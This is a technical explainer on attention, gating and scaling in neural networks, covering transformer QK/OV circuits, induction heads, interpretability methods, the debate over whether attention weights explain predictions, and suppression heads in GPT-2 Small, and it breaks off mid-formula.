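# Selective attention and gating in neural networks

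## What are attention, gating and global scaling?

Attention and gating are operations inside neural networks that strengthen some internal signals and weaken others, depending on the input. Attention sets how much a network takes from each of several places, such as the words of a sentence, and combines the results. A gate multiplies a signal by a factor that the network has computed, which controls how much of the signal gets through. Global scaling is simpler and multiplies every part of a signal by the same number, as a volume knob does with a recording. This preserves the pattern in the signal, whereas attention and gates can change the pattern by weakening some parts more than others.

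### Vectors, layers, tokens and the residual stream

Neural networks compute with vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers. A representation is the vector a network uses to encode something at one point in its computation. It can be pictured as an arrow with a length and a direction. A feature is a direction that corresponds to an identifiable property of the input, such as a word being a plural noun.

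A layer turns one vector into the next. *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists* (Yang and Wang, 2020) gives the basic form as $f(Wr + b)$. The layer multiplies the incoming vector $r$ by a matrix of weights $W$, adds an offset $b$ and applies a nonlinear function $f$ to each component. A common choice for $f$ is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training sets the weights, which are then fixed in ordinary use, but attention and gates let the effective connections vary from one input to the next.

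Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and look up a learned vector for each. Most current language models use the transformer architecture. The original transformer, described in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), had a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens for English and German and used vectors of 512 numbers. Each transformer layer computes a result from these vectors and adds it to them. The running total at each token position is called the residual stream. Within a layer, several attention heads work in parallel, each with its own learned weights. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats the heads as independent, each adding its own result directly to the residual stream. In the usual description, the layer joins the heads' outputs end to end and multiplies them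 by one large matrix. The two descriptions are mathematically equivalent, as *Transformer Circuits*, a blog review of that work, explains.

### The three operations

Global scaling takes a representation $h$ and a single number $c$:

$$h' = c\,h$$

A gate takes a vector of factors $g(x)$, which the network computes from some signal $x$, and multiplies it into $h$ component by component (the symbol $\odot$ stands for this kind of product):

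$$h' = g(x) \odot h, \qquad g(x) = \sigma(Wx)$$

The signal $x$ may be $h$ itself or something else in the network. *Attention Projection Mixing with Exogenous Anchors* (2026) gives the same general form, with separate symbols for the features that the gate modulates and the input that supplies its scores. The function $\sigma$ is usually the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A score of 0 gives a factor of 0.5, a large positive score opens the gate almost fully, and a large negative score almost closes it.

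Attention needs a little more machinery, and Yang and Wang explain it through a dictionary. Someone with a word in hand searches for the matching headword and takes the explanation printed beside it. In attention the word in hand is a query vector $q$, the headwords are keys $k_i$ and the explanations are values $v_i$. A dictionary demands an exact match. Attention instead gives every key a score $s_i$ for its similarity to the query, turns the scores into weights with the softmax function, and returns a weighted average of all the values:

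$$y = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1$$

In the transformer the score is the dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of their number of components.

### A worked example

The representation (3, 4) can be drawn as an arrow of length 5. Halving it gives (1.5, 2), which has length 2.5 and the same direction. Applying a gate with the factors (1, 0.25) to the original gives (3, 1), which has a length of about 3.16 and is turned about 35 degrees towards the first axis.

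Attention can produce the same vector by mixing values from two positions. Suppose one position holds the value (4, 0) and another holds (0, 4). If the first position's score exceeds the second's by about 1.1, softmax gives them weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The weighted average is then (3, 1), which neither position held.

The gain of a signal is the factor that multiplies it, and suppression means a lower gain. In the gated example the second component has a gain of 0.25, which is plain suppression. Amplification is a higher gain, but the first component shows why one has to ask "higher than what?". Its gain is 1, so in absolute terms nothing has happened to it. Its size as a fraction of the arrow's length has nonetheless risen from 0.60 to 0.95. Sigmoid gates and softmax weights never exceed 1, so whatever amplification they achieve by themselves is of this relative sort: the network favours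 one signal by holding back the others. (A normalisation layer further on, which rescales the whole vector to a standard size, can turn the relative advantage into an absolute one.)

Distortion is a change in the direction of a representation, or in how it relates to other representations. For example, a second vector, (4, 3), is 16 degrees away from (3, 4). Halving both vectors leaves that angle unchanged, but the gate turns them into (4, 0.75) and (3, 1), which are only about 8 degrees apart. This makes it harder for a later layer to tell them apart by direction. That may be a loss, but if the second component carried noise, reducing its influence is what the gate is for.

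Yang and Wang describe gating as controlling the flow of information "without necessarily distorting its content". This is consistent with a turn of 35 degrees, because the effect on a later unit depends on which part of the vector it reads. A unit that reads only the first component still receives 3, while one that reads a combination of both components receives a different value.

### Sorting the operations

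These operations have many hybrids, most of which can be classified with three questions. One is how many scaling factors the operation uses. Global scaling uses a single factor for the whole vector, an elementwise gate uses one for each component, and attention uses one for each position, which applies equally to every component of the value at that position. A gate changes a vector's direction only when its factors differ. If they are all 0.5 for some input, the gate is a global scaling on that input.

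It also matters whether the factor depends on the input. *ExGate* (2018), a design for directing a network's attention to chosen features, has units it calls gates, which output $a \cdot \sigma(b)$, where $a$ is a neuron's activation and $b$ is a trained constant. The network can use different constants for different tasks, but within one task the factor is the same for every input. Such a factor adds little to what the network can compute. If the next step is multiplication by a weight matrix, that matrix could absorb the constants and produce the same output without any gate. A fixed matrix can't absorb a factor that changes with the input. An input-dependent factor makes the output a product of two functions of the input, and *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) accordingly lists added nonlinearity among the effects of gating attention's output.

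The mechanisms also differ in whether their factors compete. Softmax weights must sum to 1, so one position can gain only at the expense of others, and the weights cannot all be zero. Two positions with equal scores get 0.5 each, but if a third is added with the same score, each gets 0.33, even though the original two scores haven't changed. Gates have no fixed total. Yang and Wang consider this the critical difference between attention and gating, since attention often has one focus, whereas gates can open or close for all neurons alike.

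Features can compete for attention to different degrees. *Errorless Irrationality* (2026), a cognitive science paper that models a bias in human learning, divides a set of attention gains by their $p$-norm, a measure of overall size with one adjustable parameter, $p$. At $p = 1$, the results sum to 1 and the features compete as they do under softmax, so two equally strong features get 0.5 each. At $p = 2$, they get 0.71 each. As $p$ grows without limit, both approach 1, and in that limit neither reduces the other's gain.

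| Operation | Number of factors | Where the factor comes from | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving a vector | One for the whole vector | Fixed | None |
| *ExGate* unit | One per neuron | Trained constant, one set per task | None |
| Elementwise sigmoid gate | One per component | Computed from the input | None |
| Single gate value per head | One per head at each token | Computed from the input | None |
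| Softmax attention | One per position | Computed from the input | Weights sum to 1 |

### Global at one level, selective at another

Whether a factor counts as global depends on which vector is being considered. Suppose one attention head writes (3, 0) into the residual stream and another writes (0, 4), for a sum of (3, 4). Multiplying the first head's output by 1 and the second's by 0.25 scales each output globally, so neither changes direction. However, the sum becomes (3, 1), the same vector that the elementwise gate produced, which is 35 degrees from (3, 4).

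Gated attention, which Qiu and colleagues studied in 2025, makes use of this. It multiplies each head's output by a sigmoid gate computed from the hidden states, the vectors that the layer receives. *Affine-Scaled Attention* describes the gate as a filter applied after attention. It changes how much of a head's output passes on but not the attention weights, so it offers little control over one token's weight relative to another's. With a single gate value per head, the proportions in which the head mixes information from different positions stay exactly the same. But the gate value depends on the current token, so the same head can contribute strongly at one token and almost nothing at the next. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) calls this conditional suppression. Many implementations give each component of the head's output its own gate value, which can change the output's direction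 as well as its size.

The effect of a uniform factor also depends on where in the computation it is applied. Scaling all the scores before softmax controls how selective the head is. Vaswani and colleagues used queries and keys of 64 components, so they divided every score by 8. Scores of 16 and 8 would give weights of 0.9997 and 0.0003. After the division, the scores are 2 and 1, and the weights are 0.73 and 0.27. Vaswani and colleagues introduced this step because dot products tend to grow with the number of components, and they suspected that large scores push softmax into a region where its gradients, the signals that drive learning, become extremely small.

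### Origins

Gating was the first of the three mechanisms to be developed. Recurrent networks read a sequence one step at a time and carry a state forward. They were hard to train over many steps because the error signal used for learning tended to vanish or explode as it passed back through them. *Long Short-Term Memory* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) introduced the LSTM, a network with a path along which the error flows at a constant level and multiplicative gate units that learn to open and close access to that path.

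Attention entered machine translation in 2014. Neural translators at the time encoded the whole source sentence, whatever its length, into one fixed-length vector. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, conjectured that this was a bottleneck. Their network kept a vector for every source word and computed a new weighted sum of these vectors for each word it produced. On English-to-French translation, it scored 26.75 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, against 17.82 for a fixed-vector network trained on the same sentences of up to 50 words. Their network still scored 21.50 when trained only on sentences of up to 30 words. The lead was largest on long sentences, as the bottleneck idea would predict.

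They also had a good reason to average over several words instead of picking one. To translate "the man" as "l'homme", a network has to look at both "the" and "man" to choose the French article. Both of their networks had gated hidden units, so this early attention mechanism was used together with gating.

In 2017, the transformer dropped recurrence and used attention to move information between positions, with eight heads per attention layer. It scored 28.4 BLEU on English-to-German translation, more than 2 points above the best earlier systems. It had none of the LSTM's gates, and its feed-forward layers used a plain ReLU, but later designs added gates back in several places.

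By then the meaning of "gating" had started to change. Sigaud, Masson and colleagues (2015), in *Gated networks*, applied the word to any network with connections that multiply the outputs of at least two neurons. Krishnamurthy, Can and Schwab (2020), in *Theory of gating in recurrent neural networks*, equated gating with multiplicative interaction.

*Mamba* (2023), which introduced a sequence model that works without attention, objects in an appendix to the loose use of "gating". The word used to mean a mechanism that controls whether an input enters the state of a recurrent network, and therefore how signals travel through time. People now commonly use it for almost any multiplication. The appendix gives the example $y = \sigma(Wx) \odot x$, which counts as gating under the loose definition even though many people regard it as just an activation function. Standard attention would also count.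 *Mamba* instead uses "selection" for mechanisms that pick out or ignore inputs and let them interact along the sequence.

The complaint seems fair. Yang and Wang's normalisation criterion separates attention from gates, but it puts a gate that controls a memory over time in the same class as one that rescales a vector in place. The difference matters in selective copying, a test in which a network has to reproduce a few tokens scattered among noise. A gate acting in place could suppress every noise token without solving the task, because the remaining tokens would still be at irregular distances from one another. *Mamba* offers this as a hypothesis about why an earlier model, which multiplied its input by a mask of zeros and ones, would fail the test. An attention head, by contrast, can fetch a token from any distance in a single step.

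## How does an attention head choose what to read?

In an attention head, one pair of learned matrices produces the scores that softmax turns into attention weights. A separate pair determines what the head takes from each position and adds to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues named the first pair the QK (query-key) circuit and the second the OV (output-value) circuit.

### The QK and OV circuits

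Consider a head at position $t$, where the residual stream holds the vector $x_t$. The head's query is $W_Q x_t$, each position $i$ has the key $W_K x_i$ and the value $W_V x_i$, and an output matrix $W_O$ multiplies the averaged values. Elhage and colleagues merged the matrices in pairs, which gives the same result:

$$s_i = \frac{x_t^\top \, W_Q^\top W_K \, x_i}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_i \alpha_i \, W_O W_V \, x_i$$

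Here $d$ is the number of components in a query and $\alpha_i$ is the attention weight. The matrix $W_Q^\top W_K$ is the QK circuit and $W_O W_V$ is the OV circuit. Running a model in this form would be very inefficient, but the form makes the separate roles of the two circuits easy to see. The QK circuit compares two positions. Leaving aside constant offsets, a feature at position $i$ can raise the score only if the QK matrix pairs it with something present at position $t$. The OV circuit works on one position at a time. If the attention weights are held fixed at their recorded values, the head's output is a linear function of what the positions contain.

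The split also explains why a head that promotes correct phrases can promote wrong ones too. In transformers with a single attention layer and no feed-forward layers, Elhage and colleagues found heads that link an earlier token, the current token and a likely next token. Suppose one head learns to promote both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its QK circuit relates "keep" to "in" and "at", and its OV circuit relates "keep" to "mind" and "bay", but neither circuit relates "in" to "mind". The head must therefore also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

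### An induction head, step by step

An induction head continues a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic, completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Elhage and colleagues worked out the simplest form of the mechanism in models with two attention layers. Applied to this sentence, it runs as follows:

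1. At "Sally", a head in an earlier layer attends to the token just before it. It writes "Aunt" into the residual stream at "Sally", as a record of the previous token.
2. At the second "Aunt", the induction head computes a query from the current token.
3. The QK circuit compares the query with the keys of earlier positions. It gives a high score where the recorded previous token matches the current one, so most of the weight goes to "Sally".
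4. The OV circuit reads which token stands at that position and raises the logit of "Sally". (A logit is the score from which the model computes a token's probability of coming next.)

In step 3, one head's output is part of another head's key, which Elhage and colleagues call K-composition. A model with one attention layer has no earlier head to supply that output, and they found induction heads only in models with at least two layers. When the text contains no match, an induction head attends to the first token and does almost nothing.

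To test this account, the researchers gave a model sequences of random tokens, each repeated three times. Knowing which words usually follow which does not help with these sequences, but the induction heads still attended to the right places. The model's weights also supported the account. A matrix that maps tokens back to themselves should have mostly positive eigenvalues, which are the factors by which it stretches certain directions. The induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues in both circuits, although the researchers consider this an imperfect measure of copying.

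A software bug affected one diagram in the original work. The corrected diagram still shows the induction heads depending on the previous-token head, but two of them also depend on a head that attends to the last several tokens, so the real circuit is somewhat more complex than the four steps.

### Why selection is multiplicative

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 have exponentials of 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so softmax gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 1 to the first score raises its exponential from 7.39 to 20.09, and the weights become about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04.

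The addition has multiplied the odds. The first position held about 2 times as much weight as the other two together, and it now holds about 5.4 times as much, an increase by a factor of $e$ (about 2.72). For any two positions,

$$\frac{\alpha_i}{\alpha_j} = e^{\,s_i - s_j}$$

The other two positions each lost 53% of their weight, and the ratio between them stayed the same. Adding 1 to all three scores would have left the weights unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between scores.

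Separate reasons to attend to a position therefore compound. If two matching features each add 1 to its score, together they multiply its odds by about 7.4. The weight grows more slowly as it approaches its limit of 1, so a second addition of 1 to the first score would raise its weight only from 0.84 to 0.94.

This saturation can distort estimates of importance based on gradients, which measure how much an output responds to a very small change. A weight of 0.67 changes at a rate of 0.22 per unit of its own score, while a weight of 0.99 changes at about 0.01. Elhage and colleagues point out that an induction head that puts nearly all its attention on one token could therefore produce a tiny gradient on the key. A gradient method would then assign little importance to the "Aunt" before "Sally", even though the head's choice depended on it.

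### Breaking a score into features

The QK circuit gives a formula for the score, but the score is a single number, and the formula alone doesn't show which properties of the two tokens produced it. Researchers at Anthropic had earlier built attribution graphs, which diagram how features influence one another on the way to an answer, but they held the attention weights fixed. The graph for the Aunt Sally sentence had a strong connection from "Sally" to the answer "Sally", but it didn't show why the model had read that token instead of another.

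Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled this gap with QK attributions. They first use sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that rewrite a representation as a sum of a few active features drawn from a large set. Substituting those sums into the score formula gives one term for each pair of features:

$$s_i \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \sum_{m,n} a_m \, b_n \, \left( f_m^\top \, W_Q^\top W_K \, f_n \right)$$

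Here $a_m$ is the strength of feature $f_m$ at the position doing the reading, and $b_n$ is the strength of feature $f_n$ at the position being scored. The remaining terms in the score account for constant offsets and whatever the autoencoder failed to capture. Sorting the terms by size shows which pairs of features mattered most. The method also calculates how much each head contributed to each connection in the graph, to identify the heads whose scores are worth explaining.

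In the Aunt Sally case, the heads that carried "Sally" to the answer seemed to combine a preference for any name with an extra preference for names of aunts and uncles. The record left at "Sally" was thus more abstract than "the previous token was Aunt". The heads that wrote it responded mainly to a first name at the reading position and a title such as "Aunt" or "Mr." at the position being read.

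To test the explanation, Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only from the input to the QK circuits of the chosen heads. The OV circuits could still copy "Sally". The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead. This is good evidence that the features controlled where the heads read. The intervention required a fairly large set of heads, roughly 3 to 10% of the total, and the researchers suspect that later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending.

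The method explains a position's score, but the competition between positions has to be inspected manually. In the example with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the second position's weight fell from 0.24 to 0.11 while its score stayed at 1, so a breakdown of that score would be the same in both cases. Kamath and colleagues could compute scores at all the other positions, including negative terms, but had no automatic way to pick out the ones that mattered. They also left out the effect of token position on the scores. In some of their cases, the part that the autoencoders failed to capture hid the next step of the computation.

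Contrastive covariance needs no autoencoder. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, start from a feature that they suspect the head uses. They collect pairs of queries and keys that match on this feature, and other pairs that don't match but are otherwise comparable. For each group they average the matrix $q k^\top$, which holds the product of every query component with every key component. Then they subtract:

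$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[\,q k^\top \mid \text{match}\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,q k^\top \mid \text{no match}\,]$$

Whatever the two groups share cancels out. A singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into paired directions ordered by strength, then gives the directions that carry the feature in the queries and in the keys. The number of strong pairs is the feature's rank, meaning the number of dimensions it occupies.

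Lee and colleagues tried this on Llama 3.1-8B Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, with prompts that place nine objects in nine labelled boxes and then ask which box holds, say, the jam. Earlier work had suggested that a model can find the box either by matching its place in the list to the jam's or by using its link to the word "jam". Lee and colleagues found both kinds of information in heads that attended to the correct box. List order usually took up 2 or 3 dimensions and word identity 9 or 10.

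The researchers then swapped these components between the keys of the correct box and another box. Swapping either kind alone moved some of the attention to the wrong box, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping components along the same number of random directions had negligible effects. The two features explained only part of the heads' scores.

The method's main limit is that a researcher has to know what to look for, since the matching and non-matching pairs define the feature, and the model may divide the information into different features. Lee and colleagues saw this in small heads trained on a task with known hidden variables. When a head had enough dimensions for two variables, the method recovered the correct rank of each, though the head had split the variables further into independent parts. When a head had too few dimensions, it represented both variables in shared directions,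 and the recovered ranks were wrong.

### Studying a head across many texts

An attention head may behave differently in ordinary text than in a chosen prompt. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents an interactive tool for checking this. Users can pick a head by a measured property, browse the texts where it attends most strongly, and see clusters in its queries, keys and outputs. The tool also computes QK attributions for any pair of tokens and a matching breakdown of what the OV circuit writes.

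One head's attention between places, people and teams in Claude 3.5 Haiku looked haphazard. Hand-typed test sentences suggested that the head favoured the item that did not belong. Luger and colleagues therefore wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities, including one foreign city, as "all cities in" one country. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities.

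The geometry of the QK circuit fits this. Cosine similarity runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities have an average similarity of +0.17. After the query and key matrices are applied, this average falls to −0.47, while the average for a country and cities elsewhere is close to zero. The head reverses the similarity between a country and its own cities, so pairing them lowers the attention score.

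In ordinary text the pattern was much harder to see. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the "a" in "we've had a real laugh" with a weight of 0.87. The attributions paired an Ivory Coast feature with a Zambian feature at "a". An earlier head had attended from "a" to the name of a Zambian nonprofit and written Zambian features at "a". When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight on "a" fell to 0.08. When they substituted each of the 51 other African countries, the median weight was 0.27.

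This convincingly explains one strange weight, but the researchers consider the head only partly understood. Many of its strongest examples don't fit the pattern clearly, and some have nothing to do with places. Another head in the same study did three unrelated things. It linked the two tokens of a year, linked the pieces of long words, and linked one line break to an earlier one. It handled years from 1000 to 1986 but not later ones, a cut-off that neither the attention patterns nor the attributions had revealed. HeadVis also examines one pair of tokens at a time, so these analyses wouldn't reveal a rule like "read A if it is present, otherwise B", which a head could implement by scoring A higher.

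### Do attention weights show what matters?

Long before these tools, researchers often explained a model's output by highlighting the words with the largest attention weights. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether this was justified. Most of their models passed a text through an LSTM in both directions, then combined the results with one attention layer. They reasoned that if the weights explained a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction.

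"Attention is not Explanation" tested whether attention weights agree with other measures of a word's importance, and whether changing the weights changes the prediction. Neither held consistently. On the classification tasks, attention and gradient-based importance had average correlations between 0.08 and 0.47, measured by Kendall's $\tau$, which is 0 when two rankings are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. A search for weights as different as possible from the originals that moved the prediction by no more than 0.01 often found some that were almost completely different. In one negative film review, the model's attention was concentrated on "waste". Other weights that emphasised "was" gave the same prediction, and randomly shuffling the weights changed it by a median of only 0.006.

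Jain and Wallace suspected that the LSTM was the cause. Before attention acts, the LSTM may have mixed information from every other word in the review into the vector at "waste", so the weight on that vector isn't a weight on the word itself. In simpler models that processed each word separately before attention, the correlations rose to between 0.65 and 0.81. Jain and Wallace acknowledged that gradients are not a ground truth, and that a trained attention layer might be very unlikely to produce the alternative weights.

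In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the correlation results but objected to the search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had fitted the alternative weights to each text separately, disconnected from the parameters that normally compute them. Film reviews in the data averaged 179 tokens, and the classifier reduced each review to one number. With that much freedom, it would be surprising if only one set of weights produced a given prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that attention can offer an explanation of a prediction without being the only possible one.

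They also checked whether the models needed attention at all, by giving every position the same weight. On two news datasets, this barely lowered the F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. It fell from 0.964 to 0.960 on one and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the other. Because the learned weights made so little difference there, those datasets can't show whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. When the task was identifying diabetes from hospital records, the score fell further, from 0.775 to 0.706.

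Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained complete models to make similar predictions with different attention weights. This was possible, but the weights diverged less than those that Jain and Wallace had found. To compare their usefulness, they imposed each set of weights on a simpler network that saw every word in isolation:

| Weights imposed on the simpler network | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film-review sentences | Full film reviews |
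|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from the adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The scores are F1 scores. The LSTM's weights helped a network with no access to context, so they must carry some information about which words matter. The adversarial weights did much worse on three of the datasets, but on Anaemia they were as useful as the LSTM's.

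*Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to extend the adversarial training beyond classification, but reports that it did not produce different weights for question answering or for judging whether one sentence follows from another. One training method's failure doesn't prove that no such weights exist, but it limits how far the trained adversaries can support a general claim.

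An attention weight, even a reliable one, doesn't measure the size of the vector it multiplies. Position $i$ contributes $\alpha_i W_O W_V x_i$ to a head's output, so the length of its contribution is the weight times the length of the transformed value. Kobayashi and colleagues introduced this measure in 2020. A weight of 0.9 on a transformed value of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.09, while a weight of 0.1 on one of length 5 contributes a vector of length 0.5. Elhage and colleagues use a version of the measure in their diagrams because heads often attend heavily to tokens whose value vectors are small. The measure is a clear improvement on the raw weight, though a long contribution may still point in a direction that later layers don't use.

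Transformers also have a version of the problem that Jain and Wallace suspected in LSTMs. Each position can hold information that earlier heads copied from other positions, as the "a" in the Zambian passage did. An induction head's large weight on "Sally" correctly shows where the answer came from, but it doesn't show which earlier head let the induction head find "Sally".

### What causal tests add

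Jain and Wallace changed attention weights directly and left the rest of the model unchanged. One objection is that the model would never have computed such weights itself. Later experiments on transformers avoid this objection by changing the features that produce the weights, although an altered feature can also take a model outside its normal range.

Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a yes-or-no question about whether a banana is yellow. Some heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and others did so when they didn't match. When the researchers weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one in the input to these heads' queries, attention to "banana" fell in the first group and rose in the second, and the model's answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

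Here attention was plainly part of how the model reached its answer, which supports Wiegreffe and Pinter's view that one can't treat the weights as arbitrary. But a map of the weights would have explained the answer poorly, because it could highlight "banana" for both answers. The difference was in which heads were attending and what their OV circuits wrote.

In the Aunt Sally experiment, when Kamath and colleagues froze the attention of all the heads they weren't altering, they needed fewer than half as many altered heads for the same effect. The suspected reason is that the frozen heads could no longer compensate for the altered ones. If a transformer's answer stays the same after one head's weights are changed, that is therefore weak evidence that those weights were irrelevant. Compensation doesn't explain away Jain and Wallace's results, because the LSTM models of 2019 had a single attention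 layer and no later heads to compensate.

The newer evidence also covers only part of the dispute. Lee and colleagues, who swapped boxes, and Luger and colleagues, who swapped countries, measured changes in attention but did not test whether the model's answer also changed. Kamath and colleagues did trace the effect to the answer, but only on a few prompts chosen for study. Their results justify treating a large attention weight as a lead worth testing, but do not show how often such leads are right in general.

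## How do attention heads suppress information?

Position $i$ contributes $\alpha_i W_O W_V x_i$ to a head's output, and the head can suppress information through either $\alpha_i$ or $W_O W_V$. The QK circuit can lower the attention weight $\alpha_i$, which shrinks this contribution. Alternatively, the weight can stay high while the OV circuit maps $x_i$ to an output that lowers the logit of the token at that position.

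An attention head can suppress a token by withdrawing attention from it, or by attending to it and lowering its logit. Attention weights can't be negative, so withdrawing attention can at most reduce the token's contribution through that head to zero. Suppose an earlier head has added 3 to the logit of "John". A later head that doesn't attend to "John" leaves the 3 in place, whereas one that attends to "John" and subtracts 2 from its logit brings it down to 1. Withdrawing attention also increases the weight on other positions, because softmax weights sum to 1.

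### Turning attention away from a name

The classic example of withdrawn attention comes from GPT-2 Small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads that OpenAI released in 2019. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. Over 100,000 such sentences, the model rated the right name as more likely than the repeated one 99.3% of the time, and the right name's logit was higher by 3.56 on average.

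The researchers traced this behaviour to 26 heads in seven classes:

| Class of head | Works at | Reads from | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | "went" | First "John" | Records that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token | Second "John" | First "John" | Records where the earlier "John" stands |
| Induction | Second "John" | "went" | Also signals the repetition and its position |
| S-inhibition | Final "to" | Second "John" | Turns the name movers away from "John" |
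| Name mover | Final "to" | "Mary" | Raises the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | Final "to" | Varies by head | Copies "Mary" if the name movers are missing |
| Negative name mover | Final "to" | "Mary" | Lowers the logit of "Mary" |

The name movers copy almost any name they attend to. When Wang and colleagues simulated a name mover attending only to one name, that name was among the top five logits more than 95% of the time. The answer therefore depends on where the name movers attend, which is controlled by four S-inhibition heads (the S stands for the subject, here "John"). These are L7H3, L7H9, L8H6 and L8H10, where L7H3 means head 3 of layer 7, counting from zero. They put about half of their attention on the second "John", and their output becomes part of the name movers' queries.

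To test this, the researchers replaced the S-inhibition heads' contribution to those queries with the same heads' contribution from a sentence containing three unrelated names. The name movers then attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

The S-inhibition heads signal both a word and a position to avoid, but mainly the position, which is that of the earlier "John". Altering only the position information from the duplicate-token and induction heads reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as disrupting the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the names while keeping the positions produced less than 8% of that drop.

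If the circuit relies on repetition, repeating both names should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting an extra sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", between the trip to the store and John's gift. The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence was about John. The researchers concede that someone could have thought of such examples without knowing the circuit. The 26 heads alone reproduce 87% of the model's logit difference, but a targeted search found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently. The researchers also could not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do.

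### A head that avoids its own token

S-inhibition depends on a chain of earlier heads, but a single QK matrix can also steer attention away from a token, as in L1H5, another head in GPT-2 Small. This head attends from "red" to "green" and "blue", and from "cat" to "dog", but not from "red" to "red" or even to "RED". If the text contains no related word, the head attends to the first token. Replacing the positional information with an average makes almost no difference, so the avoidance must come from the tokens' identities.

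The symmetric part of the QK matrix, $W$, reproduces this behaviour on its own. It has eigenvectors $p_i$ with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, and the score between tokens $x$ and $y$ (leaving out the usual scaling) is

$$x^\top W y = \sum_i \lambda_i \,(p_i^\top x)(p_i^\top y)$$

When $y$ is the same token as $x$, each product is a square and can't be negative, so only a negative eigenvalue can reduce the score. In a toy example, one direction represents "animal" and has eigenvalue 1, and another separates dogs from cats and has eigenvalue −1. If "dog" is (1, 0.5) and "cat" is (1, −0.5), then "dog" scores 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 with itself and 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 with "cat".

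In L1H5, 33 of the 64 eigenvalues are negative. Setting them to zero or flipping their sign makes tokens attend to themselves more while leaving the categories intact. This is good evidence that the negative eigenvalues reduce how much tokens attend to themselves. The tests measured attention scores, not the model's predictions, so the purpose of this reduction remains unknown.

### Reading a word in order to write against it

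Two heads in the name circuit looked like mistakes. The negative name movers, L10H7 and L11H10, attend to "Mary" and then lower its logit. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, explained L10H7 by studying it on ordinary web text instead of one type of sentence. The version that McDougall, Conmy and colleagues published in 2024 has the same central figures. They describe the mechanism in three steps, here for the text "All's fair in love and":

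1. Earlier parts of the model predict a token that has already appeared in the text, in this case "love".
2. The prediction is present in the residual stream, where L10H7 computes its query. The head attends back to the earlier "love".
3. The OV circuit writes against "love". Its logit falls, which leaves more probability for "war".

The head's weights support steps 2 and 3 across nearly the whole vocabulary. To test the OV circuit, McDougall and colleagues calculated how every logit would change if the head attended to only one token. For 84.70% of tokens, the attended token was among the ten that the head suppressed most. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the".

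To test the QK circuit, researchers built a query from the direction that predicts a given token and compared it with the keys for all tokens. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, the predicted token's key scored highest. The match was much weaker when they built the query from the token's own embedding. Without this second test, the first result could have come from a head that simply looked for identical tokens.

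On real text, when L10H7 gave a token more than 10% of its attention, that token was among the ten it suppressed most in 78.24% of cases. Sometimes the head suppressed a related token even more. After "prisons" appeared, for example, it suppressed "prison" most strongly. McDougall and colleagues suggest that the head suppresses words based on their meaning as well as their exact form.

### What does the 76.9% measure?

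The weights show what the head can do, but not how much of its behaviour on real text is copy suppression. To estimate that, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else the head does. They kept its output only from the 5% of source tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and replaced the rest with averages. From the remaining output, they kept only the part that lowers the source token's own logit.

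They then measured how far this changed the model's predictions, using KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions that is zero when they are identical. The comparison was with replacing the head's whole direct effect on the logits by its average:

$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{\bar{D}_{\text{copy suppression only}}}{\bar{D}_{\text{head averaged out}}}$$

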